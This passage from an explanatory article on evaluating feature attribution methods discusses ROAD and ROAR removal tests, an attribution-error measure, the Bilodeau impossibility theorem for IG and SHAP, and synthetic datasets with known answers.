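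*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this "class information leakage" and introduces a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"). ROAD fills each gap with a blend of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise. A second network trained to find the replaced pixels did much worse with this fill than with a fixed value. On CIFAR-10, results with the new fill were similar with and without retraining, so ROAD skips retraining and needs much less computation.

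ROAD reduces one flaw but is still circular. Its fill is a simple form of inpainting, so it has the same problem with pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD also has the bias towards blurry heatmaps. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD works only for images because its fill relies so heavily on their properties.

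### Checking the sum

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose abandoning removal tests, arguing that removing one element at a time ignores how elements work together. They give the example of a couple with a child. There would be no child without the man, so a removal test gives him all the credit, but it would also give the woman all the credit for the same reason.

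They would judge an explanation by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the scores are meant to explain:

attribution error = | Σ scoreᵢ − (f(x) − f(x')) |

This measure needs no fill beyond the baseline itself, but it is the same check that IG users already run to see whether they need more steps. With enough steps, the error approaches zero for any baseline, because completeness holds for all of them. It would also be zero for a method that assigned the entire change in output to one randomly chosen pixel. The measure can therefore show whether the attributions add up to the change in output, but not which definition of absence is right.

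Cui and Fan accept this consequence for baselines and let users choose any baseline that suits their needs, though they prefer an all-zero image because they think it matches how people and models perceive pictures. They drop Sundararajan and colleagues' condition that the baseline's output be near zero, since some models cannot meet it. An object detector, for example, outputs box coordinates even for a black picture.

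### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on how well IG and SHAP can do this with almost any baseline.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature varies within a small distance δ of its actual value. For instance, does the output rise or fall as income increases? The user sees only the attribution scores and may use any rule to decide. Let p be the rule's probability of being right in the worst case when the model shows the first behaviour, and q the same for the second. The theorem states that

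p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear in the following sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline for the feature lies outside the small neighbourhood at least some of the time. A black image usually meets this condition, and training data needs only one example outside.
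- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near the input and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A outputs x everywhere. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then outputs 2 − x in the neighbourhood. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Yet in the neighbourhood, increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradient at the input distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

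The baseline causes this problem because a model's behaviour between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline can produce any score, however the model behaves near the input. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help, because the baseline stays outside it. A counterfactual baseline that leaves a pixel unchanged would avoid the third condition for that pixel, but IG would then give the pixel a score of zero for every network, which is no more informative.

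Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases, because a worst-case theorem does not show that the scores mislead on ordinary networks. For one family of simple curves with random coefficients, they prove that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range to find the true answers. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower a feature, and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, including the plain gradient, which has no baseline, so the choice of baseline can't be the whole problem there.

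The theorem does not prove that IG's scores are wrong as comparisons with the baseline, since the feature in the example did add 1 to the output of both models. It is a mistake, though, to read a positive score as a reason to increase the feature, or a score near zero as proof that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

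They advise defining the task first and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs. This works well for income, since an applicant can name a realistic new value. But someone who asks whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray still has to decide what to replace the watermark with.

### Data with known answers

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph, so researchers also build datasets in which they know what matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses handwritten digits with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the patch. A simple edge detector highlighted the digit's outline, which looks more sensible to people but doesn't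 show what the network used.

Such data can show that a method fails. For example, the patch for the digit 0 is black, so IG with a black baseline would give the patch a score of zero even if the network used it to recognise the digit.

The article also introduces a dataset that casts doubt on a common check, which rejects a method if its heatmaps look the same for a trained network and a random one. The brightness of noise scattered across each picture encoded its class. An accurate network's heatmap therefore correctly showed scattered dots, much like a random network's.

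A known answer about the data is not always a known answer about the model. To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated examples with 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so they count those four features as informative and the other twelve as uninformative. When they removed the uninformative features first without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They take this as evidence that retraining gives the correct result.

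But the random term η affects all 16 features, so a good linear model can use the other twelve to estimate this shared noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing those twelve then hurts the original model because it was using them. ROAR correctly shows which features contain information about the label, but the test without retraining may better reflect what the model does.

Researchers can plant a patch in a picture to test whether a network uses that part of it, but to determine how much credit the part deserves, they must first decide what its absence would look like. Ren and colleagues did this when they generated functions with "correct" baselines.
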